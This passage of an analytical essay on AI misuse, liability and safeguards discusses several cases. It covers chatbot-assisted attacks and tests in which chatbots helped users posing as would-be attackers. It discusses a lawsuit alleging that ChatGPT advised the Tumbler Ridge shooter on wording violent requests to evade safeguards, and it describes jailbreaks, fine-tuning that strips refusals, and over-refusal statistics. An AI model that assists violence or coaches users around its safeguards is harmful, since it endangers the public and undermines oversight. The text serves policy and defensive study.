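Encouragement may matter too. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motive, and that AI is starting to supply the missing capability. If so, many people who wanted to commit violence have given up because they couldn't manage the practical side. An assistant that always suggests a next step could encourage some of them to continue.

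A model can also hinder an attacker. Its answers may include an invented step that ruins the device, or advice to seek help. Unlike reading a library book, using a model also leaves a record with a company that can read it. An estimate of uplift that counts only the useful answers would leave out these effects.

### Attacks in which someone consulted a chatbot

The counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism tracks public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the tracker had more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. ICCT uses a narrower definition and has identified at least 11 terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. Neither count measures how many attacks would have failed without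 AI.

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before it exploded. Fortune (2025) reported that police found he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, possible targets, ammunition and the law on fireworks. The local sheriff called it the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build a particular device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities, according to The Star's *Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast, police say* (2025).

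Experts disagreed about how worrying this was, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025). Livelsberger had years of military training, and a search engine could have answered most of his questions. ChatGPT may have saved him some time, but there is no public evidence that he would have given up without it.

The second bombing is harder to assess. On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus blew up his car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and putting four bystanders in hospital. According to prosecutors quoted in the Long Beach Post, records from an AI chat application showed that he had researched powerful explosives. The prosecutors did not name the application, so no company had to explain the answers it gave him.

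Bartkus also had help from a person, Daniel Park, who arrived three days after that research, stayed for about two weeks and ran experiments with him in the garage. Prosecutors charged Park with supplying explosive materials, but he died in custody before a trial could examine the evidence. According to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025), investigators could not conclusively establish what the bomb contained. It is therefore impossible to say whether Bartkus used the chatbot's information to make it.

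Other attackers used guns or knives. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes a 16-year-old in Finland who stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025 after spending months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot. In April 2026, Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over accusations that ChatGPT had advised the alleged gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Bond's *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT* (2026). As in the Backpage and FedEx cases, much would depend on what the company intended. In August 2026, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal whom they suspect of using AI to plan a school attack, but they have disclosed few details.

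The most serious case so far is the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The dispute is as much about what OpenAI knew as about what ChatGPT told the attacker.

### Tests with users who seem to be planning violence

Researchers don't have to wait for an attack to test how chatbots treat such a user. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots. The testers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. They first gave signs of violent intent, then asked about places and weapons. The test collected more than 700 responses, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

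The chatbots helped in about 75% of responses and discouraged the user in 12%, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half of the requests, and only Claude regularly discouraged the user, in 76% of its responses. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases.

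Gizmodo considered the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. The study had about 700 responses from ten chatbots, so each chatbot's rate is based on roughly 70. Small differences between chatbots could be due to chance, but the gap between Perplexity and Claude is too wide for that. The companies have since released newer models.

Some of the help consisted of ordinary facts. In one case ChatGPT supplied maps of a high school campus, which any parent might want. The test counts this as a failure because of what the user had said earlier. It therefore measures whether a chatbot takes apparent intent into account, and the 75% figure is not a measure of uplift.

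Tech Against Terrorism came closer to measuring uplift in its July 2026 benchmark. It sent almost 2,500 prompts, drawn from real terrorist uses, to 27 models. About a third of the responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began with a refusal but then supplied the material, and a careless tester might have counted these responses as refusals.

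Claude and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, came out safest, with the Chinese company MiniMax close behind. Two open models whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed did worst, complying with 89% and 100% of requests, and two models from Mistral did next worst. Changing only the stated reason for a request raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those involving knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting hold of guns. Developers seem to have prepared best for the most obvious threat. The benchmark probably understates what a determined person could get, because it used single questions in English and covered 26 of the 151 uses on the organisation's list. But it may overstate the practical danger, because it graded only text and nobody tried to carry out the advice. The laboratory trial in biology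 shows that much can go wrong when people try to complete a task, even with good answers.

### Whether the model caused the harm

A court normally asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If a bomber would have found the same instructions elsewhere within an hour, the harm probably would have happened anyway.

Uplift figures can help with this question, in a way that American courts know from cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. Nobody can tell whether one particular patient would have fallen ill anyway, so some courts ask whether exposure more than doubled the risk. Applied to models, the reasoning is that among people who succeed with a model's help, the share who would have failed without it is

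(*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁ = 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁

as long as the model never causes anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded. The share is more than half, and causation is therefore more likely than not, only if *p*₁ is more than twice *p*₀.

In the computer-based biology trial, accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, so the share is about 71%. In the laboratory trial, the estimated ratio of 1.4 gives a share of about 29%. On these figures, a plaintiff could show that a model probably caused a novice to get the right answer, but not that it probably caused him to complete the physical work. These figures are averages, and a model's effect differs between people. For a trained soldier like Livelsberger, *p*₀ was already high, and a model could not have doubled it. A model might double it for an impatient teenager with no training.

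Developers can add, correctly, that some attackers whom one chatbot refuses will turn to an open model without safeguards. But the attackers in Las Vegas and Tumbler Ridge used ChatGPT, although less restricted models were already available.

Availability elsewhere is also a poor excuse for a supplier who knows what the customer is planning. If a man tells a shopkeeper whom he is going to shoot and the shopkeeper sells him a gun, few juries would excuse the shopkeeper because another shop nearby sold guns too. A chemistry textbook's author learns nothing about any particular reader. A search engine receives a query, but usually not the conversation that explains it. A chatbot tailors its answer to one person, who may have described his target a few messages earlier.

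A 1999 US federal statute makes it a crime to teach someone to make an explosive while knowing that they intend to use it in a violent federal crime, even if the information is public. So Congress thought a known purpose could make it wrong to pass on public facts. The statute would be hard to use against a developer, because it requires knowledge and the company's staff may never have seen the conversation.

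Publishers have sometimes lost this kind of argument. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it meant to assist criminals. No developer of a general model would concede that, so plaintiffs would have to argue that the developer was careless, in particular because its model failed to refuse a user who had made his purpose clear.

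### When a company must warn the police

American law does not usually require anyone to protect strangers from another person's crime. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told his psychologist that he meant to kill a woman and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists have a duty to take reasonable steps to protect the person a patient threatens.

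The families of the Tumbler Ridge victims want something similar from OpenAI. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home, then five children and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI had flagged her account in June 2025 because of conversations about gun violence and closed it without telling the police, but she opened another account.

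EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* describes an amended complaint that the educational assistant's husband filed on 8 December. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's own investigators recommended referring the shooter's first account to the police and that the company twice refused. It also alleges that, on the second account, ChatGPT discussed firearms and mass-casualty planning with the shooter and advised her on wording violent requests to avoid safeguards. Documents filed in the case show that she had played out a school shooting with ChatGPT dozens of times, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*.

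OpenAI told Canadian officials that its reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for contacting the police. In early December it asked the court to dismiss the suits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company argued that it has no psychotherapist's duty to warn, and that more than 10,000 messages did not mention the school or any plaintiff. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused her requests more than 1,800 times and had urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times. It denied that concern for its image or value had affected the decision, or that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had taken part in it.

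The comparison with a therapist is imperfect. A therapist has professional training, knows the patient and has perhaps a few dozen others, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and has met none of them. *Tarasoff* also concerned a threat to one identifiable woman. If Van Rootselaar really never mentioned the school, OpenAI could not have warned it, but it could still have told the police about her. The 1,800 refusals show that the company's safeguards often worked, but each refusal was also a sign that something was wrong.

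The practical objection to a broad duty to report is that companies would report many innocent people. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A system that flags 90 of the 100, and only one in 10,000 of the other users, would give the police about 10,090 names, of which fewer than 1% would belong to attackers. Many of the rest would be novelists, or unhappy people who might stop confiding at all if they expected the police to contact them.

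This is a good reason not to report every automatic alert. It is a weaker reason once trained staff have read the conversations and recommended a referral, as the complaint alleges they did. By then the company has removed most false alarms, and a duty to pass on what its own specialists consider dangerous would involve far fewer people.

A duty to report only what staff have noticed would, however, give companies another reason not to look. Legislators could avoid this by requiring both monitoring and reporting, but that would reduce users' privacy. Existing US and EU rules require less than this. US law permits online services to give the police a user's messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not require them to. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten life or safety once they become aware of them, though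 it is not settled whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting.

According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in September 2026 for the costs of recovery, including a replacement school, and asked the court to order changes to how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. Survivors have also sued, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported 37 claims. OpenAI has made its criteria for referrals more flexible and promised direct contact with the Canadian authorities.

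The court will hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027. If the suits survive, the plaintiffs will have to prove both that a warning in June 2025 would have led the police to act and that this action would still have made a difference eight months later.

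## Can harmful uses be blocked without blocking lawful ones?

It makes little sense to blame a developer for a harmful use it could not have stopped. People who want developers to be liable, and legislators who impose duties on developers before harm occurs, assume that safeguards work well enough to be worth requiring. People who would leave responsibility with the user often doubt this, or think that effective safeguards restrict other users too much. Developers have now published enough figures to test some of these beliefs.

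### What a restriction gains and what it costs

Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and suggest judging a restriction by two ratios. The value ratio compares the harm from misuse with the benefit from legitimate use:

(number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)

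The targetedness ratio compares the restriction's effects on the two:

(share of misuses caught / share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a misuse it catches / average effect on a use it catches)

If the product of the two ratios is greater than one, the harm the restriction prevents outweighs the benefits lost. Those losses depend partly on how the safeguard handles doubtful requests. Passing one to a weaker model harms an honest user less than refusing to answer.

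Anderljung and Hazell expect restrictions on what a model can do to be poorly targeted, because they apply long before any harm occurs. A social network can see where someone posted a picture, and a detective can find out why, but the model's developer often knows neither. They therefore think such restrictions are warranted when later measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and a targeted restriction is available.

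Anderljung and Hazell apply this to a drug-discovery model that can also design poisons. Most other measures come too late once someone has released a nerve agent, so they would keep the model on its owner's servers, block designs above a certain toxicity, and let researchers working on antidotes apply for an exemption. An app made only for undressing people in photographs is an easier case, since restricting it would block almost no valuable uses. Phishing emails are a harder case because they look like marketing emails. For these, Anderljung and Hazell would log suspicious requests and investigate users who keep making them. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed something similar a year later.

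The ratios do not resolve disagreements about how much a use is worth. Someone who values political satire highly will judge a filter on pictures of candidates differently from someone who thinks satire is trivial.

### Filtering the training data

The earliest safeguard is to remove harmful material from the training data, so that the model never learns from it. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the data for its image generator DALL-E 2, and Stability AI removed sexual material for Stable Diffusion 2.0. A model trained on few nudes draws them badly for lawful uses as well as harmful ones.

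Filtering training data works best for sexual images and for specialised knowledge that few lawful users need, such as some parts of virology. It does little to prevent election disinformation, which requires only fluent prose and some knowledge of politics. It could make false accusations worse, since models tend to generate false claims of crimes about people on whom their training data includes too little. Filtering out the chemistry behind crude explosives would also remove ordinary chemistry that students and engineers need.

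Data filters make mistakes too. The filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed so many harmless pictures of people that the model became worse at drawing people, and Stability AI relaxed the filter within weeks.

### Refusing, or leaving out the details

In refusal training, a developer rewards a model for declining harmful requests. OpenAI used to train its models to judge what the user seemed to want and then either answer fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, shows why this worked badly for dual-use requests. The researchers asked the company's o3 model for the same technical information about fireworks in two ways. It answered the neutral version in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Someone planning a crime could therefore get the information by wording the request carefully, while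 a hobbyist who worded it badly could be refused.

Their alternative, which OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, is to limit what the answer contains. During training, a grader gives each answer a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

Detailed instructions for a weapon score 0 for safety, so their reward is zero however helpful they are. Suppose a bare refusal scores 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, while a general explanation that refers the user to professional standards scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness. The explanation's reward is six times as large, so the model learns to give the most useful answer that OpenAI's rules allow. For example, it may describe in broad terms how thieves steal cars, but not give instructions someone could follow. It should still refuse a user who announces a plan to hurt someone.

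OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 sensitive requests from real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. But GPT-5 was also better in other ways, so Yuan and colleagues trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. They then had outside reviewers compare answers to 2,000 requests without seeing OpenAI's rules.

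| Reviewers' judgement | Small model, refusal | Small model, new method | o3 (refusal) | GPT-5 (new method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer was safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Answer was the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

In the fairer comparison, between the small models, the new method improved helpfulness much more than safety. By OpenAI's automated grading, it was slightly less safe on malicious requests about crime. But its mistakes tended to be milder. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

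These results suggest that a developer can reduce over-refusal without making its model more dangerous. Reviewers still considered about one answer in ten unsafe, although the requests were much riskier than average. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a later test of several models, warns that good averages can hide inconsistent behaviour. Some models changed their response after a minor rewording, and some gave general answers that were still unsafe.

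Leaving out details makes an answer safer only when the details are what make it dangerous, as with instructions for making a bomb or a virus. It doesn't help with a forged nude, because a less detailed version would still be harmful.

### What a 99% filter does

Many developers add a filter, or classifier, a separate program that checks requests, outputs or both. Early filters were crude. Anderljung and Hazell found that DALL-E 2 rejected a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, and they expected filters on image requests to block many more lawful requests than harmful ones. Newer filters interpret language far better, but they can still block more lawful requests than harmful ones because harmful requests are so rare.

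Suppose people send a model a billion requests, of which 10,000 are harmful and the rest are lawful. A filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones. It blocks 9,900 harmful requests and about 10 million lawful ones, or roughly 1,010 lawful requests for each harmful one.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how bad the harm is. If each mistake costs an honest user ten cents' worth of time, the mistakes cost $1 million in total, or about $101 for each harmful request stopped. That is far too much to pay to prevent a rude limerick, but it might be reasonable for an email that cheats someone out of $500. If the requests concerned biological weapons and only one in a thousand would have led to an attack, preventing each attack would cost about $101,000, which is very little compared with the lives at stake.

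Even a better filter that wrongly blocked only 0.01% of lawful requests would stop about 100,000 of them, or ten for every harmful request. The case for a filter therefore still depends on how severe the harm is. Developers have good reason to use broad filters against weapons that could kill thousands, and much less reason to use them against false or offensive political statements, where blocking also prevents lawful speech. Sexual images of real people fall between the two. Each image can do serious harm, and a filter that blocked only requests to undress people in uploaded photographs would affect few lawful requests.

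The 1% in the example is higher than some companies report. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described a filter against chemical and biological weapons that cut the success rate of automated attempts to get past the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. The filter raised the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points, or 3.8 million more refusals in a billion requests. In January 2026 Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer version, or 500,000 in a billion.

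### Broad filters on a powerful model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. The company's tests had shown that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find anywhere else. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected to frustrate many honest users but accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

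Users complained that the safeguards flagged harmless requests and sometimes stopped their work midway, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In August the company reported that the new version intervened about 85% less often on biology. People could now ask about their symptoms or laboratory results, but the filter still diverted professional work in virology, toxicology and drug design.

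Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the share of sessions in which any safeguard intervened at less than 5% on average at launch. Some of those interventions were justified, so the share with a mistaken one must have been lower. Similar figures are not available for every major developer, and companies count different things (requests, sessions or test questions), so comparisons are difficult.

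Anthropic also sells the same model with looser safeguards to vetted customers under the name Mythos. Comparing the two versions gives a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on a difficult programming test and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, though part of that gap may be due to chance. Fable 5.1 was already less restricted than its predecessor. In Anthropic's programming tool, its safeguards intervened over cybersecurity about 60% less often per session.

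Safeguards against misuse can also make it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims about its model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their questions or passed them to a weaker model. Some also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days.

The improvement within two months suggests that a filter's accuracy depends partly on how much effort a company puts into it. As a precedent, Anderljung and Hazell cite the US law that limits what cardholders can lose to credit card fraud, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. Banks also have a reason to avoid false alarms, because they earn nothing from a purchase they wrongly block. A developer liable for harmful answers would have similar incentives, but its incentive to avoid blocking lawful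 uses might be too weak if damages were large and most of its users paid little or nothing.

### When safeguards fail

Broad filters do not catch everything. Soon after Fable 5's launch, someone found a way past its safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led to the model's sudden shutdown. Stokel-Walker (2026) pointed out in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that this could also hurt people who defend computer systems. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model was back by 1 July with a new filter that stopped the method in more than 99% of cases.

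That figure covers one known method and is weak evidence about methods nobody has found yet. Even blocking 99% of attempts may not be enough against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Other safeguards fail far more often, as Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark and GAO's covert tests showed. Companies have put their best filters on biological weapons and hacking, so their models may be less well protected against other uses.

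### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as writing that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company is separately delaying the training of its next model.

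In June Anthropic had released a model behind a crude filter and refined the filter later, but this time it chose to wait. A broad filter deals with requests whose purpose is unclear, but it is much less useful if determined people can get past it, and that problem grows as models become more capable.

Withholding a model is the least targeted safeguard, because it stops every lawful use for as long as it lasts. It also does nothing about competitors' models. But because developers can delay or restrict a release, a company whose filters are inadequate can't easily argue in court that the resulting harm was unavoidable. It could have released the model later, or only to vetted customers. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a system to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them.

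### Watching accounts and checking users

A filter usually checks one request or conversation, while account monitoring looks for patterns over time. Suppose the filter in the earlier example only raised a flag, and the company investigated anyone with three flags in ten requests. If the filter's mistakes were independent, the company would investigate almost everyone who made ten harmful requests, but only about one honest user in 9,000. In practice the mistakes are not independent. A virologist sets off a biology filter repeatedly for the same innocent reason, so a person still has to review the account.

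Monitoring works well against fraud and influence operations, because the same people make many requests. It is less effective against a teenager who forges one nude image of a classmate, although it can help the police find him afterwards. Monitoring also requires records, and many companies do not want a supplier reading their employees' conversations. Under a system that Anthropic is introducing for businesses, the customer stores the data and, by default, carries out any human review. This protects confidential work, but it means that a dishonest company reviews its own conduct and only the automatic checks can catch it.

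A developer can also check who its users are before giving them access. Biologists and security researchers can apply for Mythos, so a strict filter on the public version need not stop their work. Deciding who qualifies is difficult. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, only certain American organisations could use it. An amateur or a small foreign laboratory may have trouble proving good intentions. Determined people can also hide who they are. TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026) describes at least five cases in which suspected bad actors got around controls meant to block users in certain regions.

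### Marking output as AI-made

Marking a model's output lets other people find out that a model made it but doesn't stop anyone from making it, so marking burdens lawful users very little. Anthropic and 190 other signatories have adopted an EU code of practice on marking AI-generated content. Anthropic now puts an invisible watermark in text from models released after 2 August 2026. Regulators, news organisations, fact-checkers and some others can apply to use Anthropic's detection tool.

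One way to watermark text is to make the model slightly favour certain words. Suppose a secret rule puts half of all words on a favoured list. A 200-word passage without the watermark should contain about 100 favoured words, and the chance of it containing 140 or more is less than one in ten million. A 20-word post with 14 favoured words has the same proportion, but chance alone would produce at least that many about 6% of the time. The method is therefore much better at identifying articles than short posts. Someone can also weaken the watermark by having another model reword the text.

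Detection without a watermark is less reliable. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI tool from 2023 that identified 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If 100 out of 1,000 essays were AI-written, the tool would catch 26 of them and wrongly flag 81 of the 900 written by people. OpenAI withdrew the tool that year.

Watermarks are most useful against election disinformation and other fakes that depend on people believing them. They help little with sexual images and not at all with bomb-making instructions. A judge could learn from a watermark that a model probably wrote a brief, but not whether the cases it cites exist. Anthropic's watermark contains no information about the user, which protects anonymous writers but also means that investigators cannot identify a propagandist from the watermark alone.

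### What changes with open weights

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model, and people who download open weights can remove them. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, users could turn off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. People with modest skills can also fine-tune a model until it stops refusing, then share it with people who lack those skills.

Filtering the training data gives longer-lasting protection because there is no safeguard to switch off. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by removing material about dangerous biology from the data used to train models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models performed about as well as before on other subjects, and they resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous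 information that a user included in a request, so the method offers less protection when a model can search the web. It may also work less well for images, since hobbyists have long fine-tuned open image models to make nudes and shared the resulting versions.

Keeping a model's weights private does not completely prevent copying. In distillation, someone trains a new model on the answers of a better one, and Anthropic reports that some groups do this with thousands of fake accounts. These groups can then release the copy without adequate safeguards. Even so, Anderljung and Hazell argue that reducing the number of people who can cause serious harm is worthwhile, although some will get around any restriction.

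If the developer has lost control of a model, legislators could place duties on whoever modifies it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act generally treat a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold spares thousands of small businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but it also exempts people who remove safeguards by fine-tuning, which takes far less computing power. For example, fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. If training the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵, more than a million times higher.

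California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have left more of the burden on the original developer. That developer would have had to take reasonable care that modified versions of its model did not cause catastrophic harm, unless someone spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning it. Supporters could argue that a developer who publishes weights knows that people will alter them. Opponents replied that no developer can control what strangers do with a downloaded file, and that the rule would discourage open releases.

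A legal duty based on the purpose of a modification would fit the problem better than one based on computing power. The law could forbid people to distribute a model they had altered specifically to help with weapons or to make fake nude images of real people, however little computing the change took. It would need to exempt researchers who remove safeguards to test them, and the many users who fine-tune a model only because it refuses too much. People who modify models anonymously would be hard to find, so much of the enforcement would probably fall on the websites that host the files.
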